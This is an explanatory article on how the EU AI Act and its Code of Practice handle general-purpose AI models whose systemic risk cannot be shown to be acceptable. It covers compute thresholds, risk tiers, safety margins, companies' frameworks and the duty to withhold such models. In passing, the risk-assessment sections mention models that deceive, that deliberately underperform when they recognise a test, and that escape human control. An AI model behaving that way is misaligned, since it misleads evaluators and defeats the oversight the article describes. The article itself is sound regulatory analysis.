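# What the EU AI Act does about general-purpose AI models whose systemic risk cannot be shown to be acceptable

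## What does the AI Act ask of the most capable general-purpose models?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts come into application in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V deals with something further up the chain: general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on which companies build such products. The difference, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, is that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for models apply to the model itself, whatever people later do with it. (The Commission is the Union's executive body.)

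Chapter V has two levels of obligations. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models mostly have paperwork to do. Providers of the most capable models must also deal with the large-scale harm their models could cause, which the Act calls systemic risk.

### Which models fall into the class

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

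"Significant generality" is a vague phrase, and in July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that gave a numerical threshold for it. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission looks for a model trained with at least 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. The model must also be able to produce language, or images or video from text, and to do many different tasks, so a weather model would probably not qualify. The threshold is only a guide, so a model trained with less computation can qualify if it is general enough, and one trained with more can fail to qualify.

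The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. A developer based outside the EU, for example in the United States or China, has the same duties as a French one if it offers its model in the EU.

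Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the products that other companies build on the model. The Commission's examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and a model that acts autonomously and that people can no longer control as they intended.

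The same article also defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, so anyone judging a systemic risk needs some idea of both. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model at the frontier this year may therefore be unremarkable in three years, and the Commission accepts that membership of the class may change as the technology advances and society adapts to it.

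The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the class. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks. To avoid repeated disputes over benchmarks, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. This threshold is a hundred times the guide figure for counting as a general-purpose model. The Commission, citing a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

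The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on the reference website artificialintelligenceact.eu. These include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, and the model's kinds of input and output. The Commission also mentions the number of users and the model's access to tools. This route exists for models that fall below the computation threshold but become dangerous because very many people use them or because someone has built capable software around them.

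Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a provider knows the figure early. Large training runs take planning, and the provider has to reserve the computers in advance, so it can tell before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold. Article 52(1) makes use of this by requiring the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it, whichever comes first. The provider may then argue that its model, because of its particular characteristics, presents no systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

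The legislators expected the threshold to change. Recital 111, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an "initial threshold" which the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement with benchmarks of what models can do. A fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model if developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation, and it captures more and more middling models as training runs grow. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. In the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the threshold is still 10²⁵.

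### The duties

All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists them. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) adds four more duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in full. In plain words, the provider must:

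- test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm), and keep a record of it;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
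- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The second duty matters most for a model whose risks are in doubt, and it starts before release. The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a product reaches the market, but Article 55(1) expressly includes risks that stem from development, and the Commission expects its discussions with these providers to begin early in development.

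The duty is also very short. A provider must "assess and mitigate", but Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. It does not use the word "acceptable", and none of its four duties expressly bans releasing a model. The test of acceptability comes from the Code of Practice.

### Who supervises, and since when

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, acting through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Under Article 3(47), the AI Office is a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. In practice, the Office does the examining and the Commission takes the formal decisions. A Scientific Panel of experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Commission may respond by placing that model in the systemic-risk class.

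The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. The Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) confirms that enforcement started that day, as planned, and that the powers include fines.

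A provider that had a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. A model released in September 2025 had to comply from the start.

The Union amended the Act six days before the enforcement powers began, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for the models discussed here. It leaves unchanged the definition of systemic risk, the threshold in Article 51, the notification rule in Article 52 and the four duties in Article 55. It rewrites one paragraph of Article 111, on transitional periods, and adds another, but keeps the paragraph with the August 2027 date for older models. Many people describe the Omnibus as a postponement, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) agrees that it is one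 for high-risk AI systems, whose rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Omnibus makes mostly peripheral changes to this part of the law. It gives the AI Office wider supervision over AI systems, including those that a company builds on a model from another firm in the same group. A new Article 64(3) entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the provision itself allocates no money. The Omnibus also changes the standing of the Code.

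### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, adds detail to the duties that the Act states briefly. Independent experts chaired the working groups that drafted it, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, along with representatives of the member states. Signing it is voluntary. Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available, and a provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Before the Omnibus, the Commission could have approved the Code by a formal act giving it general validity across the Union. Now the Commission only assesses whether the Code is adequate and publishes the result.

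The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter sets out what providers should document and supplies a standard form. The copyright chapter covers matters such as respecting a website's refusal to let its content be collected. Both are for providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models have systemic risk. From here on, "the Code" means the Safety and Security chapter. A signatory writes a Framework, which describes how it handles systemic risk across all its models. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable using criteria it wrote itself, and reports to the AI Office before release.

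It does not have a free choice of which risks to look at. The Code specifies four that every signatory must examine:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model helps someone to cause an attack or accident with such materials, for example by supplying expertise that they lack.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct the model, change it or shut it down.
- Cyber offence: the model makes serious attacks on computer systems possible, or much easier.
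- Harmful manipulation: the model serves to distort what people believe or do, on a large scale or in decisions where much is at stake.

The signatory must also list a wider set of possible risks and look for others that its model may pose. Help Net Security's report on how the Commission described these duties in August 2026 lists the same four risks and adds threats to fundamental rights, which the Act includes in its definition of systemic risk.

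None of the four is easy to measure. A laboratory can count how many questions about virology a model answers correctly, but it needs to know how much more likely a real attack becomes, and the worst outcomes have few or no past cases on which to base an estimate. The Code therefore requires a safety margin in the judgement, to allow for capabilities that emerge after the tests, for tests that miss some of what a model can do, and for safeguards that users get around.

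The way the class is defined makes the difficulty worse. A model usually enters it because of how much computation went into its training, which does not show what the model can do. The class is also meant for models that equal or surpass the most advanced ones on record, and these have the shortest history of use. Providers will be able to make a good case that some of these models are low-risk, but for others they may have neither proof of danger nor convincing evidence of safety. A signatory may go ahead only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, which it may be unable to do honestly in those cases.

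## How does a provider decide whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable?

A signatory must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before placing the model on the market, and must decide again if something later undermines that decision. Commitments 2, 3 and 4 of the Code cover identifying the risks, analysing them and making the decision. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat these steps. The *Safety & Security Chapter* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces the full text.

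### From a list of risks to an estimate

Under Commitment 2, the signatory lists the risks that the model could pose in the areas covered by the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. The signatory then considers what kind of risk each one is and whether it would come from what the model can do, what it tends to do, or the setting in which people use it. Examples of these sources are the ability to write working attack code, a tendency to deceive people, and access to many tools with little human oversight. The signatory can remove risks from the list at this stage, but must keep the four that the Code names (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation).

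For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen. A scenario for biological weapons, for example, might follow a science graduate with no laboratory experience from a first question to a finished biological agent, and mark where the model's help would make a difference. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, and leaves the signatory to decide what that means. Careless scenarios undermine the later steps, because testers will mostly look for routes to harm that somebody has written down. The Code therefore also requires some open-ended testing, which may reveal unexpected behaviour.

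The analysis under Commitment 3 combines general evidence, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews, with tests of the model. The tests must be at least state of the art. Testers must draw out as much of the model's capability as the attacker in the scenario could, for example by giving it tools or training it further. They must also account for the possibility that the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly (sandbagging). Under the Code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most such evaluations.

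The signatory then traces how the model could lead to harm and, under Measure 3.4, estimates the harm's probability and severity. Under the Code, the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of words such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

There is a decent case for letting providers describe risk in words, because with so few past cases, a figure like 0.05% a year rests on a chain of guesses and can look more reliable than it is. But nobody can multiply a word or compare it with a numerical limit, and two companies may mean quite different things by "unlikely".

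Neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit, such as a maximum probability of catastrophe or number of deaths, above which a systemic risk becomes unacceptable. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a flexible category whose content stays unsettled, rather than resolving it. Measure 4.1 of the Code leaves the signatory to settle that content.

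### The acceptance criteria

Measure 4.1 requires criteria for every risk the signatory has identified. The criteria for the four named risks must include risk tiers. For any other risk, the signatory may use a different kind of criterion if tiers do not suit that risk.

A tier must be measurable and must describe what the model can do. It may also include the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. Each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, because otherwise a company whose model had passed every tier would have no higher level to test for. The company must also estimate in its Framework when its models will reach higher tiers, so that neither it nor the AI Office is taken by surprise.

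The Code prescribes no particular tiers, but METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, gives examples in a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches the template's cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at offensive hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the template requires the developer to check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, watch for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. A model reaches the AI research tier if it succeeds half the time at machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers, and that a company whose models have already reached the sample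 tier for biological and chemical weapons needs a second, higher one.

A risk can still be acceptable after a model reaches a tier, but the signatory usually needs stronger safeguards before it can say so. The Framework must outline in advance which safeguards each tier requires. The signatory must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable, and justify how this method "ensures" that each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. This justification is the most demanding part of the Measure, because the signatory has to show why its threshold and safeguards together keep the risk low enough.

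In the previous step, Measure 3.4 calls for an estimate of the risk's probability and severity, and the signatory must take that estimate into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. But the tiers used for that decision can be defined by capabilities alone. A signatory can therefore estimate the probability of a catastrophe and then decide using tiers that don't depend on that probability.

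### Tiers in the companies' own documents

When OpenAI announced the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its general policy on dangerous capabilities, it described two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. A model at High must have safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, notes that OpenAI commits to halting further development at Critical if its safeguards fall short.

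OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires and also serves as the company's framework under California law. It has three tiers, and the upper two read much like High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a Tier 2 model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model lets an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat or, if connected to the right equipment, can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention.

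Tier 2 is measurable in principle. Researchers could give one group of novices the model and another group only the tools available in 2021, then compare how far each gets. OpenAI still decides how large a gap counts as "meaningful".

To decide whether a model has reached a tier, OpenAI compares the model's test scores with levels it set in advance, considers other evidence such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It then assesses whether the risk remaining after safeguards is within "acceptable levels". If it is not, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk to those levels. OpenAI gives no figure for "acceptable levels" in its account of this step.

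The document falls short of the Code on manipulation. It describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory and lists no tiers, because the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be technically right, but Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four named risks, including manipulation. The document is only a summary, so the full version sent to the AI Office may contain them. OpenAI also says that it currently estimates probability and severity for the other three risks, which is harder to attribute to summarizing, because Measure 3.4 requires an estimate for every identified risk.

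Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to create a new weapon that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. By scarce, Anthropic means a few hundred people in the world.

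At CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain protections that include automatic filters on the model's inputs and outputs, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft. At CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. The policy's standard for success is that the developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through the model. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but says that it cannot commit to following it alone.

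A "strong argument" is quite close to the justification the Code requires, but it is far from a measurable limit. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In its reports, Anthropic also considers whether a model's benefits justify its risks, while Measure 4.1 does not mention benefits. Neither point shows that Anthropic departs from the Code, because it addresses legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says the framework has tiers for cyber offence, for weapons, and for sabotage and loss of control.

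Google DeepMind's policy uses critical capability levels, which mark the point where a model would pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Most risks have a single level. Stelling and colleagues report that Google matches capability levels to security levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and explains why. For example, a model that could speed up AI research needs stronger protection because a thief could use it to build still more powerful models. Google also has levels for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, but it describes them as exploratory and attaches no explicit acceptance criteria to them. The Code requires criteria for loss of control, so Google would have to supply them in another document.

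### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to include a safety margin when it applies its criteria for acceptable risk. The margin covers later growth in the model's capabilities, gaps in the tests and failures of the safeguards. The signatory may have to widen it if similar assessments have been wrong before.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider estimates that its model, without safeguards, would have a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe in any year. The provider's Framework sets the limit at 0.1% a year. The provider believes its safeguards would stop 95% of the cases, so the remaining risk is 1% × 0.05, or 0.05% a year. That is half the limit, so the risk is acceptable under the Framework.

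Now the provider adds a safety margin. Its tests may have missed something, and attackers will keep looking for gaps after release, so it assumes the safeguards stop only 80% of cases. The remaining risk is 1% × 0.20, or 0.2% a year, which is twice the limit, so the model's risk is not acceptable.

The model is the same in both calculations. The result changes at 90%, because safeguards that stop nine cases in ten leave exactly 0.1%. The provider's decision therefore depends on whether it can defend a figure of at least 90% for safeguards it believes are 95% effective. The Code calls for an "appropriate" margin but gives no formula. The margin can also apply to the unmitigated risk. If that risk might really be 3%, even safeguards that stop 95% of cases leave 0.15%, and the model fails again.

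Caution about safeguards is justified because a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests does not stop 95% of attackers, who can try again. Someone who makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, gets through at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may notice and ban the user, but a filter's test score still does not measure how much the filter reduces risk.

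OpenAI's example of a margin is to treat a model as having reached a capability threshold if it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI did this in August 2026 with a forthcoming model called Astra, because it could not rule out that the model was at Critical for cyber. This approach is cautious, as the Code intends, but it doesn't specify how sure the company must then be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 policy, makes the same complaint and concludes that the policy is not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. In the example above, the difference between 0.05% and 0.2% comes entirely from the level of assurance.

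### Models that are no riskier than an older one

A signatory can skip some of this work for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Appendix 2 calls the earlier model a "safe reference model" and the new one "similarly safe or safer". The signatory compares the two models separately for each risk.

An older model can serve as the reference if it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 doesn't have to meet these conditions. In either case, the signatory must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the signatory's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

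The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the signatory must foresee no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the signatory must know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

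A signatory whose model qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory does not have to update the Model Report every six months. The signatory still has to decide whether the risks are acceptable and explain in the Model Report why the comparison is valid.

This allows a provider to accept again a risk that it has already accepted. But if the reference model dates from before July 2025, its risk may never have been judged acceptable under the Code. The drafters' statement that accompanies the Code names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as among the most advanced models then on the EU market. Their release dates satisfy the first condition. The remaining condition is that the provider has no reasonable grounds to doubt that the risk is acceptable, which is a weaker test than Measure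 4.1, where the provider has to show that it is.

Small increases could also add up if each new model may score very slightly higher than its reference and then becomes the reference for the next one. The Code limits this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in the comparison. The text does not make clear whether a model that took the shortcut counts as having completed the full assessment. If it does not count, the model could not become a reference itself.

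The risks of equally safe models can also add up. Suppose the hypothetical provider releases a second model with the same remaining risk of 0.05% a year, and people use it alongside the first. The combined risk is nearly 0.1% a year, but the provider assesses each model's risk separately.

The shortcut will rarely be available for the most dangerous models. A company releases a new leading model because it is more capable than the last one, and a model that scores clearly higher on the benchmarks than its reference model does not qualify. The shortcut is more useful for smaller and cheaper versions. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because someone finds that its risks were not acceptable, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

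### Providers write their own test

The company that wants to release the model also decides how much risk is too much. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this in the month the Code came out, observing that acceptable levels of risk were "almost universally undefined" across the industry and that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. In the invented example, the model that failed at 0.2% would have passed if the provider had written 0.3% into its Framework.

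A provider that signs the Code of Practice must write its own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office. It must send the Office its unredacted Framework within five business days of approving it internally. By the time the model goes on the market, the provider normally also sends a Model Report, which gives a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable, the size of the safety margins, and the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. The report must compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full capability, and include random samples of what the model did in the tests. A provider that set a limit of 0.3% would have to justify it to officials who can see what other companies chose.

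That comparison partly supports the reply. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, so a company whose criteria are much weaker than its competitors' will have trouble meeting that standard, even though there is no official number. But the standard is relative, so if every company is lax, the AI Office can rely only on general words in the Code such as "appropriate". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) makes the related criticism that the Code requires measurable tiers but gives too little guidance on how to turn them into a working system of risk management.

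Providers must define their criteria in advance. CSET sees this as another protection because it stops them from adjusting their tolerance for risk when a release is due, but it does so only partly. A company must adopt its Framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, but it may update it later, and the Code does not forbid an update that loosens a criterion. The company must record how and why it made the change and send the new version to the AI Office, which could then ask about it.

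Companies sometimes change their criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had promised to release no model above "medium risk", said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in company documents, the old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification. Both changes may have been sensible, because a company learns more about a risk as its models approach it, and a threshold set two years earlier may measure the wrong thing. But an outsider who sees only the new wording can't easily tell whether the company corrected the threshold or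 changed it so that its models wouldn't cross it.

One option is for someone other than the provider to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which of those arguments are adequate. It thinks national regulation could do this, with voluntary review by auditors or standards bodies in the meantime. It does not propose that a regulator set the acceptable level of risk in advance.

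Guidance from the AI Office could introduce official risk tiers, or a range of acceptable limits, without a change in the Act, because the Code's signatories accept that they must interpret it in line with such guidance. The Code's drafters urged the Office to issue guidance as the technology develops, and suggested reviewing the Code every two years or so. But a regulator would have to defend any limits it set with the same thin evidence that the companies have.

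### How well existing frameworks meet the standard

Developers' published policies in 2025 fell far short of Measure 4.1. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight leading developers against the Measure and lists frameworks for only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists none for the three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

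Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored below 10%.

No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, although a limit needs both. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Neither company stated how likely such harm could be before the risk became unacceptable.

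These scores do not measure compliance with the Code, because the study's criteria are stricter than the Code's. The Code accepts qualitative estimates, so a company can omit a numerical tolerance without breaching it. The scores are also based on public documents, while the AI Office sees fuller ones, and some of the twelve companies have not signed the Code.

Other results are more directly relevant to Measure 4.1. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for capability, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful, which makes a tier hard to call measurable. None scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attempts to bypass them may succeed. None fully justified its claim that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the risk within tolerance,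 which is close to the justification that Measure 4.1 requires. Google DeepMind scored highest on this, at 50%, and half of the companies scored 10% or less.

The weakness seems to come partly from a lack of effort and partly from a lack of method. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. On risk analysis and evaluation, however, it would score only 39%, the lowest figure for any part of the study. Signatories had no good industry example to copy for much of what they have to justify under Measure 4.1.

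The study came out in December 2025, before the current versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. OpenAI has since added tiers for three of the four named risks to its summary for the Code, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. By contrast, Anthropic's general policy no longer commits the company to reduce the risk of its own models to an acceptable absolute level regardless of what other developers do.

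## What must a provider do when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable?

A signatory that cannot show that a model's systemic risks are acceptable must not proceed with the model. Under Measure 4.2, in the copy of the Code from the Future of Life Institute, signatories will "only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. A signatory whose tests are inconclusive has not determined this, so it must not proceed, just as if the tests had shown that the risks were unacceptable.

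The rest of the text fits this reading. The second paragraph of the Measure sets out what signatories must do if the risks "are not determined to be acceptable", and Measure 1.2, which describes the whole assessment, uses the same phrase. The phrase covers undecided risks as well as those found to be unacceptable. Similarly, a company can't sell a medicine that lacks approval, whether a regulator rejected it or the trials are unfinished. Summaries of the Code tend to leave out the undecided case. The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, for example, describes corrective action when risks are "deemed unacceptable".

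But the rule depends on the signatory's own conclusion. A signatory that wrongly concludes that a risk is acceptable can proceed under Measure 4.2, although it may have breached Measure 4.1 in how it reached that conclusion. A signatory can also often reach a decision when test results are unclear. If tests don't show whether a model could help to make a weapon, the signatory can assume that it could, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities, and then show that its safeguards are good enough for a model that dangerous. This is harder when the doubt is about the safeguards themselves, because the signatory would have to assume that they fail.

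### Precaution, and the softer words in the text

The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to put off action against a serious possible harm. In one of the Code's recitals, the signatories recognise its "important role", particularly where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment. This describes the inconclusive case well. But the recital draws a much narrower conclusion, that signatories should consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, and it does not mention release. It supports the strict reading of Measure 4.2, but the support would be weak if the measure did not contain the word "only".

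In other recitals, Signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless simpler ones can "conclusively" rule out a risk, and that they must interpret every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. But they also accept that the effort should be proportionate to the risk. A provider could therefore argue that a little remaining doubt about a modest risk should not hold back a useful model. That is a reasonable argument for testing less, but the provider would still have to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

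Measure 4.2 requires signatories to take "appropriate measures" and to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", and both phrases look like loopholes. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety section of an earlier draft and raised the question of who would decide what it meant. The final Code defines it as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under that definition, a launch date or a competitor's progress has no bearing on whether a measure is appropriate. The company still applies the definition first, and the AI Office may disagree later.

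"As necessary" lets the company choose among the ways of limiting public access to a model. It might restrict a model instead of recalling it, or leave access unchanged if a new safeguard is enough. The phrase doesn't qualify the first sentence of the Measure, and whatever the company chooses must ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds.

A signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will "soon" no longer qualify as acceptable. It may know, for example, that a method of getting round its filters is spreading, or that next month's update will connect the model to laboratory equipment. The Code does not define "soon", but a company can't rely on a favourable assessment that it expects to hold for only a few weeks.

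### How the rule changed in 2025

The Code of Practice did not address the inconclusive case until late in its drafting. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had signatories compare a model's risks with their criteria and use the result to "inform" the decision whether to proceed. One Measure dealt with risk "deemed acceptable" and another with risk "deemed unacceptable", but neither covered risk that a company could not classify, so such a company could have argued that it had no duty to stop.

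The argument would have been open to challenge, because the draft also required the report on each model to justify, by a clear chain of reasoning, that its risk was acceptable. A company with an inconclusive assessment would have struggled to write that justification. The final text makes that requirement part of the decision itself. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the same nine chairs and vice-chairs for the safety chapter as the March draft did, so a change of authors does not explain the new wording.

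METR's templates for companies show the same shift. The version for the third draft, *Safety and Security Framework*, opens with a section on "known unacceptable risks". The version for the final Code, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), has a section on "risk acceptance determination".

Other changes also made the text stricter. The draft gave examples of possible responses to an unacceptable risk, the last of which was to "otherwise address" it, while the final Code lists steps that signatories "will" take. The draft's Measure on stopping also lacked the final Code's clause about risks that will soon be a problem, although a separate Measure required companies to look ahead during training.

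However, some useful requirements in the draft were later dropped. Each company had to define at least one risk tier that it considered unacceptable, particularly without appropriate safeguards. It also had to describe the conditions under which it would stop developing, supplying or using a model, how it would stop, and how it would fall back on another model. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, commented on the draft in *EU AI Act* and welcomed this Measure because it made release decisions more transparent.

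The final Code only requires signatories to define a tier that the model has not yet reached and to outline the safeguards for each tier. A signatory can now comply without naming a capability that would make it refuse to release a model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes tiers as a way to make companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, which is a better description of the draft than of the final Code. The general duty to stop is stronger than in the draft, but the AI Office gets less advance notice of the point at which a particular company thinks it would have to stop.

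The draft also required companies to consider further safeguards even for acceptable risks, and to use their best efforts to release models in stages. In the final text, staged access is only an example of a safeguard.

### Hold back, add safeguards, assess again

When a signatory has not found the risks acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to keep the model off the market or limit its availability, as necessary, and to add safety or security measures. The signatory must also assess the model again, starting with the identification of risks. If the new assessment also fails to show that the risks are acceptable, the signatory must repeat these steps.

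A company can quickly cut off access to a model that it runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's parameters for download, it can only remove the download, not retrieve the copies. The European Commission's third draft reflected this limit by requiring steps for ending a model's availability only "if not openly released". For an openly released model, the decision whether to release it is in practice the last one that can prevent misuse.

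Restricting a model can be an adequate response even though the model is still available to someone, because "model" in the Code's glossary refers to the relevant version. Versions can differ in their safeguards or in the tools they can use, so a company may conclude that a closely controlled version is acceptable while a version for the general public is not.

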